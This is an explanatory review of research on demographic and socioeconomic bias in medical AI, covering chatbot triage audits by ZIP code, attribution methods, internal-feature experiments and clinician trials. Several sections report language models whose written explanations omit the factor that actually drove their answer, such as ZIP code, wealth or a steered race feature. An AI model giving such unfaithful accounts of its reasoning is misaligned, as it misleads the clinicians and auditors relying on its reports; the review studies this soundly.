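| Gemini | 23% (lives in a nicer postcode) | 73% (uninsured, or public housing) | 50 points |
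| Claude | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 37 points |
| GPT | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 13 points |

Gemini and Claude sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often. Gemini's average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 throughout, so the social detail changed where it sent patients but not how dangerous it rated their symptoms. The GPT result is much weaker evidence. Its lowest and highest rates both come from patients without insurance, so the 13-point spread doesn't measure a gap between rich and poor. If the true rate were always 95%, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 10 points across six batches of 30 answers. Wong also calls the GPT result suggestive rather than established.

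In the other part, the only social information was the sentence "My zip code is" followed by five digits. Wong chose six pairs of ZIP codes with very different median household incomes, and collected 150 answers per ZIP code from Gemini and 80 from each of the others. These are Gemini's results:

| City | Income ratio | Referral rate, high-income ZIP | Referral rate, low-income ZIP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
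| New York | 6.6 | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 points |
| Houston | 5.8 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 points |
| Bay Area | 4.6 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 points |
| Chicago | 3.7 | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 points |
| Philadelphia | 3.2 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 points |
| Washington | 2.4 | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 points |

Overall, Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from low-income ZIP codes and 63.7% from high-income ones, a gap of 11.4 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Wong repeated the experiment with less randomness in the model's answers, the gap was 11.9 points, and five of the six pairs differed in the same direction.

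The other two models showed no reliable effect. Claude's gap was −0.1 points. GPT's was 2.0 points, but only two of the six pairs went in the expected direction. Gaps this small could produce the reported p-values (0.31 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT) only if both models referred nearly everyone, about 98% of patients for GPT and even more for Claude. A low-income ZIP code could then barely raise the rate, and many pairs would tie. A high-income ZIP code could still have lowered Claude's rate, as stated private insurance did. The experiment therefore rules out a ZIP code effect as strong as the insurance effect in Claude, but not one too weak to change which of the three actions the model chooses.

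It also can't show that Gemini was responding to income, because Wong did not control for racial composition or urban density, which can differ between rich and poor ZIP codes. Comparing pairs of ZIP codes with similar incomes but different racial compositions would help separate the effect of income from that of race.

None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code itself. Even if answers mentioned the ZIP code whenever it changed the referral, they might be only a minority, because most patients would have received the same referral anyway. But these explanations contained no sign of the 11-point gap. When patients stated their circumstances, 26% of the three models' answers contained words about access, cost or insurance, but almost all of these mentions were incidental.

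### Whether poorer patients should be referred more often

There is a reasonable case for Gemini's extra referrals. American emergency departments must treat patients whether or not they can pay, while an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist appointment next week. Doctors consider this when deciding where to send a patient. Wong takes this argument seriously and does not claim that the referrals were wrong.

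Wong replies that a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood, not the patient's own access to care, and that a patient who asked only about symptoms cannot correct an assumption the answer doesn't mention. The strongest point is that Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from high-income ZIP codes to the emergency room, although these symptoms need urgent attention in everyone. Differences in access to specialists might justify sending a poor patient there, but they don't justify telling a rich patient with the same symptoms to wait. The disparity is therefore at least partly undertreatment of the rich, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in human care.

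These results all come from one symptom profile. A trial run with abdominal symptoms was uninformative because every patient was referred to the emergency room. The effect might be smaller, or reversed, for chest pain or a psychiatric complaint. Still, the results show that an audit limited to stated attributes can miss a model's reaction to a proxy, and that the reaction differs between models. An instruction to ignore where patients live only halved the gap.

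### Larger tests

In a much larger study, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social details about the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, but they recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having high incomes. Because these differences go in opposite directions, they could cancel out in a score that measured only how much care the models recommended. For this reason, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), an audit of emergency triage for children, counts cases rated too urgent separately from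 cases rated not urgent enough.

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* examined 9,600 nursing care plans written by GPT-4 and found that they varied systematically with patients' social characteristics. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* calls demographic bias pervasive, although some of its evidence is about models as old as GPT-3.5.

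The evidence on race is less consistent in recent models. In November, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain treatment, using six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, in case models are more careful when they see an explicit label. In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The results also ruled out a full-point difference in every comparison of rated pain, which was on a ten-point scale.

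That is good evidence against a large racial gap in pain ratings, but the evidence on opioids is weaker. In their smaller first study, Young and Matthews could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in recommendations for strong opioids. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race. Depending on that choice, the same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers. Young and Matthews also cite an audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in emergency priority, while race, language and insurance did not. A hospital can't infer from these studies how its own model will behave on a different task, so it has to run the test itself.

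### Stated reasons and computed attributions

An auditor cannot rely on the model's explanation to avoid all this repetition. SHAP values and occlusion scores measure how the output responds to changes in the input, whereas a stated reason is more output. The model generates it word by word, as it generates the recommendation, and nothing ensures that the two match. Wong's answer format lists the reasoning after the recommended action, so a model that follows that order makes its recommendation before it starts to justify it.

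Occlusion would have worked for the ZIP code. The test would replace a low-income ZIP code with a high-income one and measure the change in Gemini's referral rate, which was 11.4 points. Wong ran this same experiment, so the attribution would add nothing to the audit.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the mismatch between stated reasons and actual influence. They used a second language model to find the facts in a question and then to remove or change each one. For a fact $C$ in question $x$, the causal effect is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$:

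$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c'\in C'}D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $C'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c'}$ is the question with the new value, and $D_{KL}$ measures how different two distributions are, with zero meaning they are the same. Matton and colleagues then counted how often the explanations cited each fact as a reason. They call an explanation faithful if the facts it cites are the ones with large effects, and measure this with a correlation.

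One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. GPT-4o usually declined to choose, and often stopped declining when Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, so much of the hidden influence was caution about a sensitive topic, not necessarily prejudice.

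On 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients, the faithfulness correlations were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all with wide uncertainty. The main failures concerned clinical facts. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never cited it. Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the models' explanations rarely cited those details.

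That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a large difference in referrals can be a small effect on this scale. The gap between Gemini's referral rates of 63.7% and 75.1% would count as only about 0.03, the same as the effect of the bake-sale tasks, which barely influenced GPT-4o. A method designed to find the main reasons for an answer can easily give an 11-point social gap a negligible score.

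A model's explanation can also be biased even when the patient's background doesn't affect its recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model that knows a patient's background may add assumptions about their lifestyle, pain or likelihood of taking medication. A doctor who reads these assumptions may treat the patient differently.

### Do attributions to identity words track bias?

The most direct test of attributions in language models comes from hate-speech detection. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, collected online comments that mention a race, gender or religion, and had models label them toxic or not. For each comment, they calculated two numbers:

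- Unfairness is the change in the model's confidence in its label when words for one group replace words for another, for example "white" for "black".
- Reliance is the attribution of the identity word, or the one furthest from zero if there are several.

They then calculated the correlation between the two separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values. If attributions detect biased predictions, the correlation should be high. The table shows the results for race from some of the 16 versions of attribution methods they tried. BERT is an older, smaller model that they trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a small chatbot-style model that they only prompted.

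| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods' scores correlate with bias, but only weakly in the newer model, where the correlation of 0.32 means that measured reliance explains about 10% of the variance in unfairness. The two gradient rows differ because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, each with its own gradient. One row averages these gradients, which lets positive and negative values cancel, while the other measures their overall size regardless of sign.

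KernelSHAP's result of 0.02 for Qwen3-4B is no better than chance. This may be due more to how Wang and colleagues ran it than to a flaw in Shapley values. KernelSHAP took about a third as long as occlusion on that model, which suggests that it tried few combinations of words, so its estimates were probably noisy. An auditor would not have detected such differences with standard tests of attribution quality. For BERT, the method that scored best on those tests had a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness.

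Even occlusion falls short, partly because deleting a word is different from replacing it. Suppose a model gives a comment containing "black" a 70% chance of being toxic, and 30% with the word deleted. Occlusion attributes 40 percentage points to the word. If the same comment with "white" also gets 70%, the model treats the two groups identically and the unfairness is zero. The attribution shows that the model reacts to race being mentioned, but not that it reacts differently to different races.

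Wang and colleagues also found that attributions could not reliably pick the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a validation set ranked the models better, and ranked the chatbot-style ones perfectly. Attributions did no better than chance at predicting which models had the largest gaps between groups in accuracy or in false positives and false negatives. This agrees with the earlier examples in which attributions were identical despite an error gap.

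Attributions did identify unfair answers better than asking a language model whether bias had influenced them. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about its own 4,000 labels, it flagged only 86 as biased, and those were fairer than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 of Qwen's labels, with an average unfairness of 4.42 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the others. Flagging the half of the comments with the largest gradient attributions to identity words gave an average of 5.02 points for that half and 0.09 for the other. Asking the models to list the most influential words worked better than asking Qwen about bias, but worse than using the gradients.

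Attributions can help an auditor choose which of thousands of patient notes to check with a direct swap, which is the experiment's most useful lesson for health. Its figures may not carry over to health, because it used short comments, a yes-or-no label and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also left out models that reason in writing before they answer, because the attributions then went mostly to the reasoning instead of the comment. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model does not have.

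The method also needs a list of identity words, and many proxies in medical text would not be on it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models infer who users are from their writing style and change medical recommendations accordingly. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatising language in medical notes made all nine models tested recommend less intensive treatment. If staff use such language more often about one group, it becomes a proxy for that group even though it contains no identity words.

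### Finding race and gender inside a model

A researcher with full access to a model can bypass the words and look for race or gender in its internal activity. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B, an open model. They asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients it described were women, against about 76% of real patients in the United States. To find where the model represents gender, they used activation patching:

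1. Run the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the model's activity at the word "Male" in one layer.
2. Run the request for a patient with multiple sclerosis, and replace the activity at one word in the same layer with the saved activity.
3. Check whether the model becomes more likely to describe a man, and repeat for every word and layer.

A single middle layer had the largest effect on the patient's sex. When the researchers at least doubled the strength of the saved activity there, every invented patient was a man, and the descriptions stayed fluent. Race was harder to change because it involved several early and middle layers, and patching several at once worked better than patching one.

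Ahsan and colleagues then patched gender or race into 1,000 real hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for White patients, although the race result varied considerably between prompts. Stating race in the text instead gave a gap of 4.3 points. The patched activity was twice its normal strength, so the 8.25-point gap may overstate how much race affects the model's answers on ordinary notes. The researchers also found small differences in how highly the model ranked the correct diagnosis, but they tested only one case for gender and one for race.

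This experiment goes further than the X-ray tests that only recovered race from a network, because it changes the internal signal and measures the effect on a decision. But it still starts from a concept the researchers chose. Sparse autoencoders can show associations that nobody thought to look for. These networks rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

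In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They gave the models hospital discharge summaries from Black and White patients and looked for the features that best predicted the patient's race, which only 4.3% of the summaries mention. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African-American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

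To test whether the feature affects decisions, Ahsan and Wallace turned it up while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. If $z_r$ is the feature's activity and $z_{\max}$ that of the most active feature, the new value is

$$z_r'=z_r+\alpha z_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Across 500 hospital summaries, the share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for White patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. The prompt also asked for the patient's race, and the models usually gave it as Black after the change. Yet none of the explanations for the risk mentioned race. They cited stress, anxiety or medication instead.

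The researchers knew what caused the answer, so they could tell that the explanation omitted it. They can be less certain about what the feature represents. It responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to race, so it may raise the predicted risk partly through its association with violence. The experiment shows that the models link these ideas internally, but not that writing "Black" in a real patient's notes would raise the predicted risk by anything like 51 points.

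### When switching off a feature changes little

If a feature represents race, switching it off should make the model rely less on it. This worked when Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients. The share of invented patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse, from 85% to 52% for gestational hypertension and from 99% to 73% for fibroids.

It barely worked on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace added the patient's race to hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also asked both models whether to offer pain medication in written cases. Changing race from White to Black shifted the log-odds of "yes" in all five comparisons. The largest shift was 0.51, for fibroids, enough to raise a 50% chance to 62%. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, and the larger one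 for White patients.

Switching off every feature related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, did not change the racial gap in three of the five comparisons. It reduced the gap for fibroids by 0.05 and the gap for gestational hypertension, originally 0.18, by 0.03. Switching off race features in five layers instead of one was no more effective. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) also adjusts a model's internal activity, and tests the result by swapping patients' gender. It reports that its method reduces errors from irrelevant features but does not eliminate them.

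Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race depends on a few features in a one-line description of an invented patient, but is spread out and mixed with medical concepts in a long clinical note. Correlated inputs cause the same problem in a risk model, where removing one proxy for race leaves others that carry similar information. Switching off more features might remove more of the racial signal, but some of them would also carry information about pregnancy, blood pressure or drug use that the model needs. Someone would then have to decide whether a feature labelled "cocaine use" represents a medical fact about the patient or a stand-in for race, which can't be determined from its label.

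## Whether people recognise a proxy in an explanation

An attribution chart can show a doctor how far "specialist visits" moved a risk score, but not whether few visits mean mild illness or poor access to care. If readers mistake a proxy for an ordinary medical fact, even a correct attribution won't help them find the bias. In one experiment, clinicians saw X-ray heatmaps, and in another, lay people saw charts about loan applicants. In both, participants mostly accepted the biased model's outputs.

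### Clinicians and a model that treated age as pneumonia

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with an X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They judged two cases without a model. In six others, they saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and about half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The model was deliberately biased in three of these six cases and standard in the rest.

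trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three kinds of bias. Each clinician saw one of them:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

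The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Of the three triggers, only age is on the HHS list of protected attributes. The "pneumonia" heatmaps came from a network that the researchers trained to predict age and presented to clinicians as a pneumonia model. They highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. Co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heart failure heatmaps highlighted body fat.

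Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how each kind of help changed that.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Each case required three judgments, and the model was biased for only one of them. If accuracy on the other two stayed the same, an average loss of 11.3 points means a loss of about 34 points on the biased diagnosis.

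Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out a recovery of more than half. But heatmaps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so even the 2.3 points may have little to do with clinicians noticing the bias.

This proxy should have been easier to recognise than most. Pneumonia infects the lungs, so a highlighted collarbone is suspicious even to someone who doesn't connect it with age. Readers would have no such clue if a network used the insurance signal, which repeats across the whole chest.

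Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. They might also notice that the heatmap highlights an odd location, but blame the heatmap instead of the score. The trial measured diagnoses and treatment choices, which can't show where the clinicians' reasoning failed.

Clinicians saw a heatmap only if the score was above 50, and all three biases pushed scores up. A model that underestimated heart failure in women would give many of them scores below 50, and their doctors would see no heatmap under the same rule.

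### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared a model that used a protected attribute directly with one that used a proxy for it. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university, and some of these were women's colleges. One logistic regression model used gender, and the other used the university instead.

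The 350 participants were lay people in the United States. Each judged ten applicants, five women and five men, and saw the model's prediction for each. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Of the participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of the inputs' contributions, and the other 144 did not. For a numerical input, the bar showed the model's weight multiplied by the applicant's scaled value. This equals the interventional SHAP value if the scaling sets the average to zero.

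Nobody mentioned fairness during these ten decisions. Afterwards, all participants learned that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those with the university model also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that proxies exist, with ZIP code as a proxy for race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

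Goyal and colleagues measured recognition by how strongly people agreed, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair across genders, and by whether they gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. They measured the fairness of decisions by gender parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. In the table, "n.s." marks changes that were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

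| Model and change | Fairness rating | Named unfairness as a reason | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: add charts | −0.89 | +33 points | −0.13 |
| University: add charts | +0.11 (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| University, no charts: disclose bias and college link | −0.42 | +16 points | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| University, with charts: disclose bias only | −0.43 | +3 points (n.s.) | +0.10 |
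| University, with charts: disclose bias and college link | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |

The charts helped people notice the bias when a bar was labelled "gender", but not when it was labelled "university". The charts made decisions less equal in both cases, even where they helped people notice the bias. They lowered the acceptance rate for women by 13 points with the gender model and 7 points with the university model, while the rate for men hardly changed.

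Participants' comments suggest this happened because the charts gave them a reason to accept the model's predictions. Without charts, people used their own impressions of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With charts, they took the model's weights as facts about a college's quality. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college, and another that a mixed college was "listed as a good one".

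However, the charts also raised participants' accuracy, by 4 points for the gender model and 2 for the university model. Women in these data repaid less often because the researchers had built that in to imitate biased records, so participants who followed the model predicted the recorded outcome better. The same problem arises with the care-management model, which predicted costs accurately. In the clinician trial, by contrast, the biased scores led to wrong diagnoses.

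### How much the disclosures helped

The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result, but it compares the same people before and after a disclosure. Every participant received at least the bias disclosure, and all had just answered a survey question about gender fairness, so some of the improvement could come from that question or from practice.

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the college information. This information made people 19 percentage points more likely to name unfairness as a reason, which is well beyond chance. The difference in parity is only 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.05, so it could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that information about a proxy helps people recognise it, but not that this information makes their decisions fairer than a general warning would.

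People who saw both the chart and the full disclosure were 15 percentage points more likely to name unfairness than people who saw neither, but their parity was only 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance. The disclosures mostly offset the harm the charts had done. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend disclosures when people will see explanations anyway, but don't recommend the combination as a way to make decisions fairer.

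Some participants recognised the bias but still accepted it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### From loan applicants to patients

The participants were not lenders, but the Michigan trial is evidence that working in their own field does not make doctors defer less to a model. Newer evidence for this comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which repeated an earlier study of lay people, this time with physicians. In the first of its two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

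The physicians saw each result immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 50. The lay people had made the same kind of mistake. The study shows only that physicians also defer to a wrong classification. It can't show whether they would recognise a proxy, because the AI gave no explanations and the drug was invented so that medical knowledge could not help.

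Clinicians might recognise proxies better than the participants in the loan study did, because a doctor who treats Medicaid patients knows what Medicaid coverage usually implies about income. But health proxies are often harder to dismiss than a borrower's college, which has no obvious connection with repaying a loan, because specialist visits, missed appointments and past costs all carry real medical information. The size of the effects in the loan study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital, although people there would probably also have difficulty recognising proxies.

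Research on how clinicians read charts of named inputs gives some reason for concern that they could miss a proxy. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP charts, and many felt that the explanations matched their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Comparing a chart with clinical experience is a sensible way to catch gross errors but a weak way to detect proxies. Sicker patients see more specialists, so a cost model's chart with specialist visits near the top would look right even if the visits were acting as a proxy.

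In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Attributions could therefore make clinicians think better of a biased model without improving their decisions.

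The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes more favourable evidence. In 11 of its 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched what the system could do, although three of these also reported problems such as over-reliance. One study varied whether the recommendations were correct and found that explanations helped clinicians accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Those results may not extend to proxies. A doctor can notice that a wrong recommendation doesn't fit the patient, but when a score is too low because of poor access to care, the patient's record seems to justify it.

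*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more relevant test. The researchers secretly shuffled the contributions in an insulin-dosing model's explanations, and experts checked that none of the results was medically plausible. This tests whether clinicians notice a wrong explanation, but with a proxy the explanation is correct and the prediction is unfair. Researchers could test whether clinicians recognise a proxy by giving them accurate SHAP charts from a model trained on cost, with and without figures on how each input differs by race.

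### Putting the association beside the attribution

Those figures belong on the chart itself, because people may forget a notice they saw in a training session or a model's documentation. Some of the loan judges had seen the list of colleges but later couldn't remember which ones were mixed. One judge suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts.

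For patient 8 in the table of eight patients, the chart could look like this:

| Input | Patient's value | Attribution | How the input differs by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | +10 | Average of 3 in both groups |
| Private insurance | no | −15 | 100% of White and 50% of Black patients have it |

The attributions are the same as before, but the last column shows that the 15-point reduction comes from an input that differs between the groups. Group averages or percentages are probably easier for a clinician to use than a correlation coefficient. The column is also useful when race is an input, because SHAP divides credit between race and inputs such as ZIP code. Popoola and Sheppard call this split technically correct but socially misleading, since neither bar shows the combined effect.

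The column has to come from measured data, so the hospital needs to know the race or socioeconomic status of at least a sample of patients. It would also miss a proxy made of many weakly associated inputs unless the chart added a row for their combined contribution. A doctor who discounted chronic conditions just because their rates differed by race would be ignoring illness. The column also wouldn't help with a chatbot like Gemini, whose written explanations never mentioned the ZIP codes that changed its advice.

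A chart could show how much each input contributes to the model's bias instead of to one prediction. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with 48 lay people making parole decisions. Its method resembles the permutation score of Little and colleagues but does not retrain the model. The charts used random numbers because the researchers had no access to the real model.

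For each participant, they calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and White parole candidates, ignoring its direction. The average was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with AI recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided ones. But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large differences by chance. For someone with no bias who is right with probability $p$ on $n$ decisions, split evenly between the groups, the expected difference is about

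$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Participants were right about 60% of the time, so this gives 28, 20 and 14 points. The decline expected from chance alone is therefore about 14 points, almost as large as the 15.5 points that Daish and colleagues found. They had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the charts help.

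## Whether explanations can show that a bias is being corrected

Developers who find a gap between groups usually try bias mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds to shrink the gap. Some then compare the model's attributions before and after to show clinicians what the correction did. This comparison can show that the model now weighs its inputs differently. It is much weaker evidence that patients are better served, because attributions can change without any improvement for patients, and vice versa.

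### Rankings before and after mitigation

Anderson and Visweswaran made the most detailed comparison. They trained four types of model on each of three datasets and compared Black people with everyone else. The first dataset covers feverish children aged two or younger at a Pittsburgh hospital, and the models predict urinary tract infection from seven yes-or-no inputs, including race. The second is the COMPAS data on reoffending, with nine inputs. The third covers 24,468 patients taking anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat, and the models predict major bleeding within a year from 210 inputs.

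Their mitigation method, exponentiated gradient reduction, puts a price on unfairness. It looks for a model $h$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(h)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,[\text{gap}_k(h)-\varepsilon]$$

Each gap is a difference between the groups in true or false positive rate, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for exceeding it. The algorithm trains an ordinary model, raises the penalty for any gap above $\varepsilon$, uses the penalties to reweight the training examples, and trains again. After many rounds it has a mixture of models and picks one at random for each prediction.

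The method reduced the equalized odds difference substantially in two of the three datasets. The ranges cover the four types of model.

| Data | Equalized odds difference before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 0.294–0.536 | 0.033–0.159 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Reoffending | 0.309–0.401 | 0.029–0.065 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Bleeding | 0.002–0.077 | 0.002–0.044 | 0.68–0.99 | 0.68–0.99 |

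The bleeding results deserve less weight than the others. The logistic regression's precision, recall and accuracy are only possible if about half of the test cases were bleeds, but only 2.3% of the patients had a bleed. The researchers apparently added copies or synthetic versions of the patients with bleeds. If they did this before splitting the data, the test set contained near-copies of training cases, which would explain the more complex models' 99% accuracy and perhaps their small gaps.

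Anderson and Visweswaran then ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new rankings. A correlation of 1 means the ranking did not change. The numbers in brackets are for Black people and for everyone else.

| Model | Urinary infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 (0.89, 0.96) | 0.95 (0.97, 0.90) | 0.96 (0.96, 0.95) |
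| Random forest | 0.93 (0.96, 0.86) | 0.85 (0.72, 0.87) | 0.93 (0.94, 0.84) |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 (0.82, 0.89) | 0.88 (0.87, 0.80) | 0.95 (0.95, 0.82) |
| Neural network | 0.61 (0.57, 0.75) | 0.67 (0.80, 0.70) | 0.91 (0.92, 0.76) |

With seven inputs, the correlation is $1-\sum d_i^2/56$, where $d_i$ is the number of places that input $i$ moved. A value of 0.96 therefore means that two neighbouring inputs swapped places, and 0.93 means that two pairs of neighbours did. A value of 0.61 requires much larger moves, for example if two inputs three places apart swap and two other pairs of neighbours also swap.

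The paper describes many of these rankings as significantly different after mitigation, but it tests only whether the correlation is distinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.93 across seven inputs fails the strictest version of that test and counts as a change, while 0.76 across 210 inputs passes easily and counts as stable. The correlations are more informative than these labels, and they show that logistic regression kept nearly the same order, that neural networks changed most, and that the shift could differ considerably between racial groups, though not in a consistent direction.

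### Whether a bigger shift means a bigger improvement

In these results, the size of the shift in ranking is a poor guide to the amount of bias removed. The equalized odds difference fell by at least 0.24 for every type of model on the reoffending data, but could have fallen by at most 0.075 for any of them on the bleeding data. Yet the logistic regression's ranking hardly changed in either case (correlations of 0.95 and 0.96). The neural network's ranking changed more on the bleeding data, where there was little bias to correct, than the logistic regression's did on the reoffending data. Correlations over nine and 210 inputs aren't strictly comparable, but the shift seems to depend more on the type of model than on the amount of bias removed.

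The largest overall shift, 0.61, accompanied a correction that left the neural network missing nearly all urinary infections. It found 73 of the 138 infections in the test set before mitigation and only two afterwards, based on counts derived from the published recall, precision and F1 score. After mitigation it flagged only five of 387 children, and its accuracy of 64% was the same as if it had flagged none. A model that flags almost nobody will have a small equalized odds difference, because its true and false positive rates are close to zero in every group.

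The ranking of features can also stay the same when a bias is completely corrected. Suppose the model in the table of eight patients gave 20 points to everyone instead of only to patients with private insurance. All four patients with four conditions would then score 60 and get an offer, and the error gap between Black and White patients would fall from 50 percentage points to zero. Insurance's average absolute SHAP value would fall from 7.5 to 0, while that of chronic conditions would stay at 10. Conditions would still rank first and insurance second, so the rank correlation between the SHAP values before and after the change would be 1. The values themselves would show the change, which is a good reason not to reduce them to ranks.

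Anderson and Visweswaran did not retrain their models without the fairness constraint for comparison, so some of the changes in the table could also be variation that retraining normally produces.

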